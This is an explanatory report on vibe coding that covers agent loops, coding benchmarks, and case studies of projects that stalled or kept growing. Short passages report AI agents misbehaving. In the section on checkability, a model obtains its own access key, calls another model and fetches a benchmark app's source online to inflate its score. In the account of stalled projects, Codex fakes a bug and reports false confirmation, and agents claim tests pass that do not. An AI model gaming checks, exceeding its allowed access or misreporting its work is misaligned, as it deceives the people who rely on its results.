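# Vibe coding: where prompt-driven programming works and where it breaks down as projects grow

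## What is vibe coding, and what is claimed about growing projects?

Vibe coding is a way of making software in which a person tells an AI model what the program should do, runs the result to see whether it works, and asks for changes, without reading the code. The model is a large language model, which produces text, including computer code, in response to a written request (a prompt). People with no training in programming can work this way, and experienced programmers sometimes do so for prototypes and small tools. Many programmers believe the method works for small new projects but stalls at some point as they grow, when further prompts break as much as they fix or take more effort than they are worth.

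### Where the term came from

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also led AI work at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He was using Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models. He spoke his requests aloud, accepted every change, and no longer read the diffs, the listings of lines that a change adds and removes. He pasted error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away.

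Karpathy raised the problem of growth in his original post. "The code grows beyond my usual comprehension," he wrote, adding that he would have to read through it for a while to catch up. He judged the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", a limit on the software's importance as well as its size. *Vibe Coding*, a research review by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), reports that the post drew about 4.5 million views. By November 2025, Collins English Dictionary had made the term its word of the year.

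The term's meaning had begun to broaden long before that. Within weeks, people were calling any code written with AI help "vibe coding". The programmer Simon Willison objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025). He uses the term for building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. If a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and could explain to someone else how it works, Willison regards that as ordinary software development, even if a model wrote all of it. Reviewed work of this kind is usually called AI-assisted programming, though the software author Martin Fowler prefers "agentic programming" in *Vibe Coding* (2026). Karpathy himself came to favour "agentic engineering", as humancoder reported in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* a year after the original post.

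Michels and colleagues adopt Willison's boundary and point out that productivity research has most directly measured developers who review and test the model's output, which puts them outside vibe coding. Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, start from a similar idea, that developers judge code by its results, but define vibe coding as an engineering methodology, with planning-driven and test-driven variants and human code review as one source of feedback. Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, calls the phrase a "suitcase term" because people use it for everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined workflow under human oversight. A result about developers who review and test the code may not hold for those who don't, so this report notes which practice each study below covers.

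Individual programmers also move between the two. In a reply that Willison (2025) reposted, Karpathy wrote that he rarely went "full out vibe coding" and more often still looked at the code and added complexity slowly. Willison has moved the opposite way. In May 2026 he admitted with some discomfort that he no longer reviews every line his tools write, even for software in serious use (Willison, 2026, *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*).

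Part of the reason is that the tools got better. Karpathy wrote one later project almost entirely by hand because he found AI agents "net unhelpful" for it, according to Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of Vibe Coding Says Vibe Coding Can’t Cut It*. In a February 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote that such agents "basically didn't work" before December 2025 and basically had worked since. Findings about AI and code are therefore hard to use without knowing the model and the date.

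### One cycle of a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands, and repeat these steps until its output indicates that the task is done. The program, called the harness, is needed because a model on its own can only produce text. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a model also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time.

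Suppose a small theatre sells tickets through its own website, and the manager types "give members 10% off".

1. The harness sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools the model may use.
2. The model answers by requesting a tool: a search of the project's files for the word "price". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back.
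3. The model asks for the file behind the checkout page, and the harness adds its text.
4. The model requests an edit. If the buyer is a member, multiply the price by 0.9.
5. The model asks the harness to run the project's tests. One fails, and the error message shows that the program crashed on a visitor who had not logged in and so had no membership record.
6. With that message now in the conversation, the model requests a second edit, so that visitors without an account pay full price. It asks for the tests again, and they pass.
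7. The model writes "Members now get 10% off" and requests no further tool. The harness hands control back to the manager.

The theatre is invented, but the steps closely follow an example in *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request, which is the stopping rule Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A single prompt can set off hundreds of tool calls.

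That stopping rule doesn't guarantee that the work is right. In the simplest arrangement, the model judges that it has finished, and the person then checks the result by hand. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of adding a "like" button to a page. A vibe coder checks by using the program. The theatre manager logs in as a member, sees £18 where the page used to show £20, and moves on.

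A model can only work from text that fits in its context window, which also has to hold its output. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of one. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages, and recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 take a million, or roughly 2,500 pages. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and detailed instructions from early on can get lost. A big project will not fit in any case, so the agent has to search for the relevant parts, and many people suspect that this is a cause of stalls.

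### Regressions, debt and complexity

A project's codebase is all of its source code. Suppose the theatre's codebase also contains a confirmation email that calculates the ticket price with its own copy of the price rule. After the change the manager requested, the checkout charges a member £18, but the email still shows £20. Programmers call this a regression, because a later change broke something that used to work.

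The tests did not catch it because none of them covered the email, and the manager looked only at the checkout page. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the codebase and compare the results with what was expected, so it can catch a regression only in behaviour that a person or an agent wrote a test for. Fowler warns that a model's output also varies from one run to the next, so a request to improve one feature can introduce errors in parts of the program that should not have changed.

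The remedy is to keep the price rule in one place and have both the checkout and the email use it. Changing the structure of code without changing what it does is called refactoring. Until someone does it, every new price rule needs two edits, and someone may forget one of them. This extra future work is called technical debt, and it comes from code that was quick to write but is hard to change. Technical debt is especially awkward for a vibe coder because it doesn't show when the program runs. The manager could ask the agent to tidy up the code, but has no direct way to tell whether it needs tidying or whether the agent did it well.

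The theatre's site began as new code (also called greenfield), which is software with no earlier design to work around. A few years later, it has customers with saved bookings, a connection to a payment company, and a bookkeeper whose spreadsheet needs the sales figures in a particular order. It is now mature code (brownfield), and any change has to account for those users, connections and past decisions. A vibe-coded project that succeeds will also become mature code. Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI's productivity gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code, but none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this.

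Growing projects run into trouble mainly because of complexity, meaning the number of parts that depend on each other. One part depends on another if changing the second can break the first. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the number of possible connections grows much faster than the program, although a good design leaves most pairs unconnected. Lines of code measure complexity only roughly. A table of 2,000 seats adds 2,000 lines and hardly any complexity, while a 40-line price rule adds a lot if the checkout, emails, refunds and accounts all rely on it. But line counts are easy to get, and for many projects they are the only figure anyone publishes.

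### Three claims to test

The claim that "vibe coding hits a wall as the project grows" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The strongest claim is that beyond some size, agents can't change a project at all. It would gain support if agents failed at changes in a large codebase that they manage in a small one, if more attempts did not help, and if a competent programmer could still make the change. If a programmer couldn't make it either, the change might just be very hard. The claim would be weaker if agents made working changes in codebases far above the supposed limit, or if the limit rose with each generation of models, since it would then be a temporary limit of particular models. Large programs built by agents show that agents can work at that size. But if engineers designed the structure, wrote the tests or read the code, such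 programs don't show whether someone who only prompts could have built them.

A more modest claim is that projects have no ceiling, but each change takes more tokens, prompts or repairs than the one before. The technologist Matt Webb, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that agents "grind problems into dust": given enough time, an agent will solve a problem even if that takes a trillion tokens. If Webb is right, the ceiling claim is false, but a project can still stall because hardly anyone will pay for a trillion tokens to fix a booking form. Webb's point was that people want quick solutions that leave the code easy to maintain. Fowler also expects trouble with maintenance, arguing that very low-quality code is difficult to modify "even for an LLM", though he allows that better models may one day cope with the worst tangles.

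To test whether vibe-coded projects get harder to change as they grow, researchers would keep the model and the difficulty of the changes fixed and measure time, tokens or regressions per change. An increase as the project grows would support the claim and a flat result would count against it, but an increase needs two qualifications. Handwritten code also gets harder to change as it accumulates, so the increase is evidence about vibe coding only if it is steeper than in comparable code that people read and kept in order. A long session also gets more expensive even when the project stays the same size, because the harness resends the whole conversation on every call. Providers charge less for the repeated part, and a fresh session clears it, but researchers who never start one could mistake the effect of a longer conversation for the effect of a larger codebase.

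The last claim is that as a project grows, the people building it lose the understanding they need to steer it, or to repair it when the agent cannot. If this is true, people who never read the code should do worse than those who did at finding a fault, judging a proposed design or writing a useful next prompt, and the gap should widen as the project grows. It would count against the claim if people who never read the code could steer just as well by describing what they see on the screen, or if a programmer new to the project could learn the code quickly when needed.

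Leaving code unread does not necessarily cause harm. In his 2026 post, Willison compares his agents to another team in a large company. He would use that team's image-resizing service by following its documentation, and read its code only if something went wrong. This works because he can read the code when he needs to. In 2025, Karpathy's code had grown beyond what he understood, but he too could have learned it by reading it. Someone who cannot program does not have that option, so not understanding the code could end their project. Programmers' experiences may therefore be a poor guide to those of non-programmers, and vice versa.

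Better models could let vibe-coded projects grow larger before they break down, or slow the rate at which changes get harder, but their effect on the owner's understanding is less obvious. A capable agent might explain a codebase to its owner on request, but it might also give the owner less and less reason to look at the code. Willison sees that risk in his own work. Each time a model writes correct code that he did not check, he becomes a little more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

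## Where does prompting alone work well?

Prompting alone works best for small programs that their makers can check by using them. Typical examples are a one-off script that renames a folder of photos, a habit tracker for one person, a prototype to show to colleagues, and a simple website with accounts and a database. A single prompt can also add a small feature to an existing program, especially one that uses a common framework (a ready-made structure for building applications).

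People can build software by prompting without being programmers or using English. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a woman who built *ExcursiiScoala* ("SchoolTrips"), an app for managing school trips, because she and her colleagues needed one at work. She wrote a specification of what the software must do, had Google AI Studio build the app, tested it and corrected its bugs. The specification, the tool's replies and the app are all in Romanian. A follow-up, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), covers testing and debugging by prompt, using Gemini 3.8. Doctors also build tools this way. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) recommends chatbots for small, focused tasks, and browser platforms such as Lovable and Replit for people who also want help with hosting and a database. These accounts show that non-programmers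 can succeed, but they don't show how often such projects fail.

These projects tend to meet four conditions. First, the person asking knows everything the program has to do and can write it down in a page or less. Second, the result is easy to check. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) points out that apps with a visible interface can take a person a long time to write but are easy for a user to judge. Third, errors are harmless, as when a habit tracker miscounts a week. Fourth, the program has a short life, so nobody has to fix its technical debt. Karpathy's "throwaway weekend projects" meet all four conditions.

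### Small tasks in a Rails application

The website of Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for web applications, publishes a benchmark that compares models on a fixed set of tasks. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2 September 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted each of 21 small tasks three times and succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, or 92%. The model solved all but one of the tasks at least once. A typical run took 5.4 minutes and cost about $1.20. Claude Opus 5 also succeeded in 58 runs, but cost more. The weakest of the 17 models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, succeeded in 65% of its runs.

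All the tasks concern an existing application called Writebook. Each is a bug report, a security finding or a feature request, worded as someone would normally file it. The agent works alone from that single prompt, and hidden tests then check how the program behaves. The set-up is close to vibe coding because nobody reads the code. However, a vibe coder could ask for corrections, and would have no hidden tests to show which runs had gone wrong.

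In the first round, in August, every run of all eight models solved the same six tasks. The failures Kryukov and Petrov describe occurred on tasks whose requests left something unspecified. One task asked the models to erase a user's account, in the spirit of European privacy law, without making the scope clear, and only 8 of 24 runs solved it. The hardest task was a bug in deleting embedded images, where the visible fault hid another one. A vibe coder who checked only the page could easily have seen the first fault disappear and accepted the work.

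Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI* attributes the benefit of a common framework to standard names and folders, and to decades of public Rails code that models can learn from. The makers of Rails have an interest in that theory, and their own benchmark only partly supports it. Each task tests whether a model will use a particular built-in Rails function that the request doesn't mention. Claude Fable 5.1 used the right function in 41% of runs, the best result so far, and wrote its own code instead in 28 of the 63 runs. Such code can pass the tests, but it leaves more to maintain, which matters little in a script that its owner will soon delete.

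The high scores were limited to small tasks. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026), published later in September, reports results for 20 feature requests in another application, Fizzy. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 32%. GPT-6 Astra led with 35% at its default setting and 53% at maximum reasoning effort. The application and tests also differed, so these figures can't show how much of the drop comes from task size.

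### Whole web apps from a written description

Building a whole app has an advantage over adding a feature because there is no earlier design to respect. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 descriptions of web apps written from a non-technical point of view, 50 of which were held back for the test. The apps range from a personal habit tracker to a tool for approving a company's purchases. One, "Zeeter", is a small social network where people post short messages, follow each other and search.

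The agent has up to five hours to build the app from the description. It starts with an empty workspace and can use a browser, a database service, and test versions of email and card payments. A second agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then opens the finished app in a browser and clicks through 6 to 23 workflows, such as signing up, posting a message, commenting on it and signing out. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. The app's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and the model's score is the average over the 50 apps.

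The best model in the March 2026 paper, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.8%. On 11 November the leaderboard of Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), kept by the company that runs the test, had Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 93.8%. A selection from that leaderboard shows how far scores have moved and how loosely they follow price:

| Model | Score | Cost per app | Time per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | $1.53 | 31 min |
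| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | $11.91 | 76 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | $26.88 | 76 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1017) | 87.7% | $0.58 | 16 min |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | $22.13 | 41 min |

Gaps of a point or two near the top mean little, because there are only 50 apps and the grading agent agreed with human reviewers on about 86% of steps. A score of 93.8% also doesn't mean that 94 apps in 100 work completely. In March, the five best models averaged between 51% and 62%, but only 8.8% of their apps passed every workflow.

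Another benchmark, *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), does count fully correct results. Its tasks are based on apps that people had built on Replit, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 46% of the tasks entirely right on the first try. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was passing 87.8%, according to *Vibe Check* by Vaezipoor, whose firm is an investor in Replit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the later one covers more apps and includes only building from scratch. Still, both benchmarks show a large improvement within months.

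These scores may overstate or understate what a vibe coder would get. Vals AI made the descriptions longer and more complete than many of the prompts people type into vibe coding tools, so that independent developers could build an app that passed every test. A two-line prompt leaves the model to decide many of the details the descriptions specify. But the benchmark also allows no follow-up, while a real user who notices a missing feature can ask for it. In March, missing features caused 47% of the failed workflows in apps that started.

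A model that does well on small tasks can still do poorly on whole apps. GLM 5.3 Flash solved 83% of the small Rails runs at about five cents each, but scored only 31% on Vibe Code Bench. Scores also varied with the app's purpose. In March GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77% on apps for personal use, 63% on apps someone might build to start a business, and 49% on internal company tools, which often need different permissions for different kinds of user.

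### Checkability and difficulty

To explain where AI coding succeeds, Michels and colleagues argue that "the decisive variable is not difficulty but verifiability", meaning whether the request is complete enough to check the result against. An agent that can run a test, reproduce a crash or see a compiler's error message can keep correcting its work, and the same feedback limits the damage from a wrong answer. Without such feedback, errors go unnoticed. Generated documentation, for instance, can read well but be false, and it can't be run to expose the errors. The argument comes from comparing many earlier studies, not from an experiment that varied checkability while holding difficulty fixed.

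Across the 16 models in the March Vibe Code Bench paper, those that used the browser more to test their own apps tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. GPT-5.2 made about 26 browser calls per app and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex made about 9 and scored 37.9%. Better models may test more, so the correlation doesn't prove that testing caused the higher scores.

A check also has to measure the right thing. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash at first solved 37% of the Fizzy feature requests at maximum effort, which would have put it second. Kryukov and colleagues found that it had obtained the access key for its own model, used the key to call a different model with web search, and fetched Fizzy's source code online. After they blocked this, it solved 17%.

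For the models of early 2026, success depended on how hard an app was to build, not only on how easily a user could check it. In March, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on apps that needed neither payments nor email and 30% on the seven that needed both. Ease of checking doesn't explain the gap, because a user can check payments and email about as easily as other features, by seeing whether the order goes through and the message arrives. But these apps are harder to build because separate services have to stay in sync.

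Whether an app needs payments or email matters much less now. Thirteen of the 50 test apps need one or both. Even if every point Claude Fable 5.2 lost in November came from those thirteen, it would still have averaged 76% on them, more than GPT-5.3-Codex scored on the apps that needed neither.

A calculator for scaffold planks is an example of the opposite case, a program that is easy to write but hard to check. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) gave models a request in the voice of a construction foreman who wanted a small tool to tell him whether his planks would break with two men on them. US safety rules require a scaffold to hold at least four times the intended load. One model's script assumed two workers of 180 pounds each and a plank that could bear 500 pounds. It should have required 1,440 pounds, but it compared 360 with 500 and reported that the planks were safe. A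 foreman who ran the script would see a clear answer and no error message, and he would need to know the safety rule himself to spot the mistake.

The plank script was one of 450 that Uddin collected by putting 150 requests to each of three models. Of the 384 that ran without crashing, 174 (45.3%) got the safety logic wrong with no sign of an error. Another of these approved a ten-foot trench for entry with no protection against collapse. GPT-4o-Mini tied for the highest share of scripts that ran, at 95%, but 56% of those contained silent errors, the highest rate of the three models.

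The 45% figure comes from small, older models, so it is not an estimate for current frontier models. Uddin tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to represent what a worker might use for free on a phone. Each model got one prompt and no chance to correct its work. The instructions told the models to make up test values for anything missing, which probably raised the number of scripts that relied on invented figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the scripts from its own knowledge of the rules, and software developers, not safety specialists, checked a sample of its grades.

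In the same study, scripts relied on invented site values more often when the request was incomplete. Under the same instructions, this happened in 87% of cases when the request imitated a worker who left out key facts, compared with 65% when it imitated a safety manager citing regulations. A newer model might well know the scaffold rule and ask for the strength of the planks, but the foreman still couldn't tell by running the script whether it was correct.

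### A tournament against students in 2025

Hard tasks were a much bigger obstacle in 2025. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis, 2025) used a course assignment in which programs run rival delivery companies. The programs bid against each other for parcels and then plan routes for their vans, and the most profitable company wins. Forty programs written by language models, some by vibe coding, competed against 17 that people had written before such models were available. Graduate students wrote 12 of the 17, spending two or three weeks on them, and the other five were baselines from a university laboratory.

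Over nearly 40,000 matches, student programs always took the top five places, and very simple baselines beat 33 of the 40 model-written programs. When Danassis gave the best-performing model the winning student's program to improve, the new version fell to tenth place.

The models failed at a task that was only partly checkable. The code ran, and anyone could play two programs against each other and compare profits to see which one won. But there is no known best answer, so the comparison couldn't show how much better a program could be.

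The tournament used GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek's R1, which are now old models. On the November 2026 leaderboard of Vibe Code Bench, GPT-5 scores 20% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.4%, while the leader scores nearly 94%. The tournament is good evidence that code could run and still be poor in 2025, but weak evidence about what a current model would write.

### Enrichlead and security

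In March 2025 Leonel Acevedo announced on X that he had built Enrichlead, an online service for finding sales leads, with Cursor and without writing any code by hand. He had paying customers. Within days he reported that strangers were bypassing the subscription, running up usage on his paid accounts with other services, and filling his database with junk. Acevedo, who was not a programmer, had trouble working out what was wrong and shut the service down.

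Enrichlead was a new product, so years of accumulated changes can't explain the failure. Its security holes were the kind that ordinary use doesn't reveal. A founder who tries out his own service learns that a paying customer can get in, but not whether someone who hasn't paid can too. The theatre manager in the earlier example would have the same problem. She can log in as a member and see the £18 price, but she would probably never think to send the server a forged order with a price of zero.

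High scores for whole apps don't show that the apps are secure, because Tran and colleagues did not test for security weaknesses. Their method may even favour apps with lax access controls. In March, 15% of the failed workflows came from apps that blocked something they should have allowed, most commonly because of wrongly set database access rules. An app that lets everyone do everything would avoid that kind of failure, and would lose points only if a workflow tried something that should be forbidden.

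Models can repair security holes when someone points them out. One of the Rails tasks is a report like those professional security testers write, and Claude Fable 5.1 fixed every finding in it. But someone first had to find and write down those weaknesses, and a vibe coder who has only tried an app as an ordinary customer would have no such list to give the agent.

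## What do people report when a project stalls?

Accounts of stalled projects usually describe a slower decline than Enrichlead's, which failed within days of its launch, before growth could have caused much trouble. At first, prompting works well and new features come quickly. Then the agent builds something the project already has, a repair breaks another feature, and the agent reports that a job is done when it isn't. Eventually the owner faces a fault that they can't find and that more prompting won't fix. Most of these accounts are blog posts about a single project, and few include every step, so they are better evidence of what a stall looks like than of how often one happens.

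### From quick progress to a fault nobody can find

People most often report early speed. For *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) collected remarks by and about vibe coders from blogs, forums and news articles. Of the 132 remarks about what the work was like, 64% described fast and easy progress.

Duplicated work can go unnoticed for a long time because the program still runs. Alberto Fortin, an experienced developer whom Willison quoted in *After months of coding with LLMs*, gave one example in May 2025. He was using Claude and Cursor to rewrite an existing system with a programming language and a database that were both new to him. When he finally reviewed the code, he found two similarly named files in the same folder that clearly did much the same job with differently named functions. Anyone who later changes one file and forgets the other will cause the same kind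 of regression as the theatre's ticket email.

Regressions also come from loose requests. *vibe regression*, an August 2026 post on the blog of poets & processors, describes a WordPress plugin that lost working features as its author added new ones. The author, who has programmed on and off since the 1980s, asked Claude for each feature and pasted the code from its answer into the plugin. The first few versions worked well, but later, when a request was too loose, the new code dropped something the author had assumed would stay. An agent that could search the files and run tests might have avoided some of these losses.

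Some people never manage to fix the code. *When vibe coding turns into an unfixable mess*, an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a slider with animated transitions that its author had mostly built before letting AI take over. Each fix broke two more things. The author spent a whole day on one visual effect that had picked up another's fade. After spending about $50, the author gave up because the code had so many flags and functions that it was unreadable.

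False reports of success make all this harder to notice. In *Vibe Coding Failure Patterns and Solutions*, a field guide that accompanies their book, Kim and Yegge (2025) warn of agents that report passing tests when the code doesn't compile or no tests exist. They advise running the tests yourself.

Dan Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a more elaborate case. In 2025 Luu asked OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5 or 5.1, to find which past change had introduced a bug. After some obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Something felt wrong, so he tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had set up an artificial browser environment that faked the bug. The next change it named was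 the right one, and Luu still thought the exercise had saved him a lot of time. But someone who couldn't run both versions would have had only the video as evidence.

The owner often can't diagnose a fault because the useful information never appears on the screen. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, gives the example of a journal app with a button for an AI summary. When the request fails, the agent's code catches the error and records it in the browser's developer console, where a vibe coder is unlikely to look. The page keeps showing "Generating…", so the owner can only tell the agent that the summary doesn't appear.

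### ObjectiveScope in early 2025

Daniel Bentes gives one of the most specific accounts. He had AI tools, Lovable and Composer (the agent in the Cursor editor), write 99.9% of an application called ObjectiveScope. The work took 27 days and more than 1,700 commits (saved sets of changes).

*The Reality of "Vibe Coding"* (Bentes, 2025) reports that the tools at first turned descriptions into working features within minutes. Beyond about 5,000 lines of code, they began to lose track of the system. They rebuilt features that already existed and broke others while making unrelated changes. Different parts of the code handled the same kind of job in different ways.

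Later the design became hard to change. Files of more than about 500 lines were risky to modify, and the program's early division into components became more or less permanent. Bentes could not effectively refactor code that spanned many components. Bugs that a programmer could have fixed in minutes often took hours of prompting.

Bentes did not abandon the project. He concluded that it proved AI-only development possible, but with drawbacks that enthusiasts rarely mentioned. His account is therefore much stronger evidence that changes get harder as a project grows than that projects reach a size where progress stops. The 5,000-line figure is his own estimate of when the trouble started. He did not publish a count of failures before and after that point, and a different design might have delayed the trouble. He advised settling the structure before building anything, keeping components small,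 and repeating the important context in every significant prompt.

### Experienced programmers in 2026

Reading the code doesn't always prevent a stall. PragDave's *Failing Faster*, an undated essay that was online by June 2026, describes a drawing program that its author had written by hand over about eight years and that no longer ran with current tools. Claude got it running again. It then merged the language from one version with the animation from another, and within an hour all the tests passed. For a week, new features came so fast that the author found the pace intoxicating.

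In the second week each feature took longer, and changes caused regressions. Sometimes fixing one part broke another, and fixing that broke the first again. The author had been reviewing the changes and steering the work, so this was not vibe coding in the strict sense. When he stopped to read the code as a whole, he found duplication, local fixes for general problems, and many special cases.

PragDave had seen code like this before, when he consulted for teams in trouble. Those teams had taken 18 months or more to reach that state, while he took 18 hours over five evenings. In his view, AI speeds up an old problem that programmers know how to handle. He stopped adding features and started refactoring, which is hard for someone who can't read code.

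Complaints continue with the models of late 2026. Evan Merz, a former Meta engineer, now generates all his code with AI at another large technology company because his employer expects it. *AI usage generates a fragile codebase* (Merz, 7 November 2026) describes agents that write many tests of trivial functions but miss whole types of user. Changes arrive so quickly that his colleagues skim them. Merz associates agentic coding with a rise in incidents affecting customers, and says each takes longer to resolve because fewer developers understand the code.

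If Merz is right, a team of professionals can lose its understanding of a codebase much as a lone vibe coder can. His evidence is thin, though. He gives no incident counts, model names or codebase sizes. He describes incidents mounting over "a year or two of agentic coding", but he left Meta only in May 2026, so he can't have watched his current employer's code for that long.

Two other recent reports describe similar problems, both from people with something to sell. *Dex Horthy*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation in September 2026, covers an experiment in which Horthy's company, HumanLayer, let coding agents work unattended and ended up with code it considered unmaintainable. The company is built around the argument that this is what unattended agents produce. *7 signs your team is losing control of your AI-built app* (Torgunakova and Turner, 2 December 2026) includes among the signs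 fixes that break something else and proposed changes that nobody on the team understands. Torgunakova and Turner write for Evil Martians, a consultancy that sells engineering help to such teams.

A project can also stall for reasons unrelated to its size, such as a new model. Steve Yegge built a harness called Gas Town, which he mostly used to improve Gas Town itself. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, Yegge (2026) reports that it worked brilliantly with Claude models up to Opus 4.6 but broke down with Opus 4.7, which kept proposing more adjustments to the harness and never got on to other work. Gas Town had other problems too, but Yegge calls the new model the final straw. After Claude Fable 5 came out, he went back full-time to Wyvern, a video game he began in 1996, because he finally had a model capable of helping with it.

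### Projects that kept growing

Some projects grow past every claimed limit. Alair Joao Tavares, working alone with Claude Code, built NZR Gym, a fitness platform with phone and watch apps, a web panel for administrators and a server. He took the figures in *From Zero to 533k Lines of Code in 42 Days* from the project's git log, the record of its changes. They average nearly 12,700 lines a day, more than one person could read closely.

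The total may overstate the project's size, since a git log can include generated files and lines that someone later deleted. Even if only a fifth of the lines were real and still in use, the project would have over 100,000. Because 42 days is a short time, the account can't show how the platform will fare when its owner has to maintain it.

AkitaOnRails' *From Zero to Post-Production in 1 Week* (2026) reports 274 commits in eight days with Claude Code to build a four-application system that sends a newsletter to real subscribers every Monday. The author published the post on 20 February as the end of the story. The follow-up, *Software Is Never 'Done'*, reports that by 1 March the project had 335 commits and its tests had grown from 1,323 to 1,422. Over the same period, another of the author's projects went from 50 commits to 103 and gained face detection.

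This isn't a success for vibe coding, and the author doesn't present it as one, calling AI programming by itself "a recipe for disaster". More than a thousand tests would catch many regressions before a subscriber saw them. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a person decided the architecture and every change had to pass tests that start the entire server.

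Willison's recent experience is more striking because his projects were already mature. In November 2026, he used Claude Fable 5.2 to work through problems he had been thinking about or putting off for several years. This led to eight releases across two of his projects, Datasette and LLM, in three weeks (Willison, 2026, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*). He knows both codebases well, so his results are weak evidence of what an owner without that knowledge could do.

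Another way to avoid a stall is to keep projects small. In *Vibe coding, one year later*, Scheinfeldt (2026), an academic, describes starting with a scheduling app called AcadiMeet and still building with Claude a year later. When the app he used to record his swimming was about to disappear, he built a replacement called Swim Log. He is adding small separate programs, so we can't tell from his year of success whether any one of them could grow tenfold.

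### Nine kinds of failure

DAPLab tried to study failures more systematically. Its researchers vibe-coded more than 15 applications with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit, adding features step by step. Claude and Cline both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used each app's important features, recorded every failure, from small visual faults to crashes, and sorted the hundreds they found into nine patterns. They tested up to November 2025 and published the results in January 2026.

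| Pattern | DAPLab's example |
|---|---|
| Layout doesn't match the request | A calendar shows its days in one long column instead of a grid |
| App loses track of its current state | Dragging a task to a new place leaves the list in the wrong order |
| Business rules are wrong | A discount for large orders applies to expensive items instead |
| Data errors | An update uses the wrong one of a ticket's two ID numbers |
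| Connections to other services fail | The agent uses a placeholder access key, so a request fails |
| Security holes | Ordinary users get answers drawn from private code |
| Repeated code | Two functions each contain the same connection set-up |
| Poor awareness of the codebase | The agent rewrites an algorithm that an existing library provides |
| Errors stay hidden | A failed request leaves "Generating…" on the screen |

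The discount example shows how a wrong rule can pass a quick check. The shop wants to take 10% off any order over $40, but the agent's code takes 10% off each item over $40. If the owner tests it with a single $50 item, the code gives the correct price of $45. But a customer who buys three $15 items gets no discount, even though the order is over $40.

Most of these failures could happen in an app's first hour. The researchers reported an effect of project size only for codebase awareness, where failures increased as the number of files grew. Agents sometimes edited the wrong component or didn't update every part affected by a change. This fits the accounts of stalled projects well. But the researchers didn't give failure rates for different numbers of files or say when the increase began. They also built no comparable apps by hand, so their results can't show how much of the increase is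 specific to agents.

Some of DAPLab's results are also dated. DAPLab attributed layout faults partly to agents being unable to see the interface, but the agents in Vibe Code Bench can open their apps in a browser. DAPLab's testing also ended at about the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out, on 24 November 2025. Willison regards that release as the first of three jumps in coding models' abilities over the following year.

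### Who gets stuck

Fawzy and colleagues concluded that people without programming experience are the most likely to get stuck. They can build a product but can't debug it, so they keep pasting in errors and accepting whatever fix the model returns. Experienced developers also accept flawed code to work faster, but they have the skills to repair it.

Of the 154 sources the review considered, 101 met its standards for quality and first-hand detail. The researchers extracted 518 remarks from these and sorted them by theme. Of the 132 remarks about experience, 17 described a struggle to get prompts right and 14 (11%) described a breakdown or an abandoned project. Another 132 remarks were about checking. In 36% of those, people skipped testing or review, and in 18% they simply trusted the output.

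The 11% is a share of remarks, not a failure rate, and one article can supply several remarks. The authors also warn that people who choose to publish their experiences may not represent everyone. Someone who gives up on a booking form will probably not write about it, and neither will someone whose form works.

The conclusion about who gets stuck is based on examples from several sources, not on a comparison of failure rates between beginners and professionals. The paper says that 29% of experienced developers adjust the code by hand or add tests, but its table gives 29% as the share of all remarks about checking. The review also left out experienced developers who carefully supervised the AI. Its conclusion is plausible and fits Acevedo's trouble with Enrichlead, but the review did not test it.

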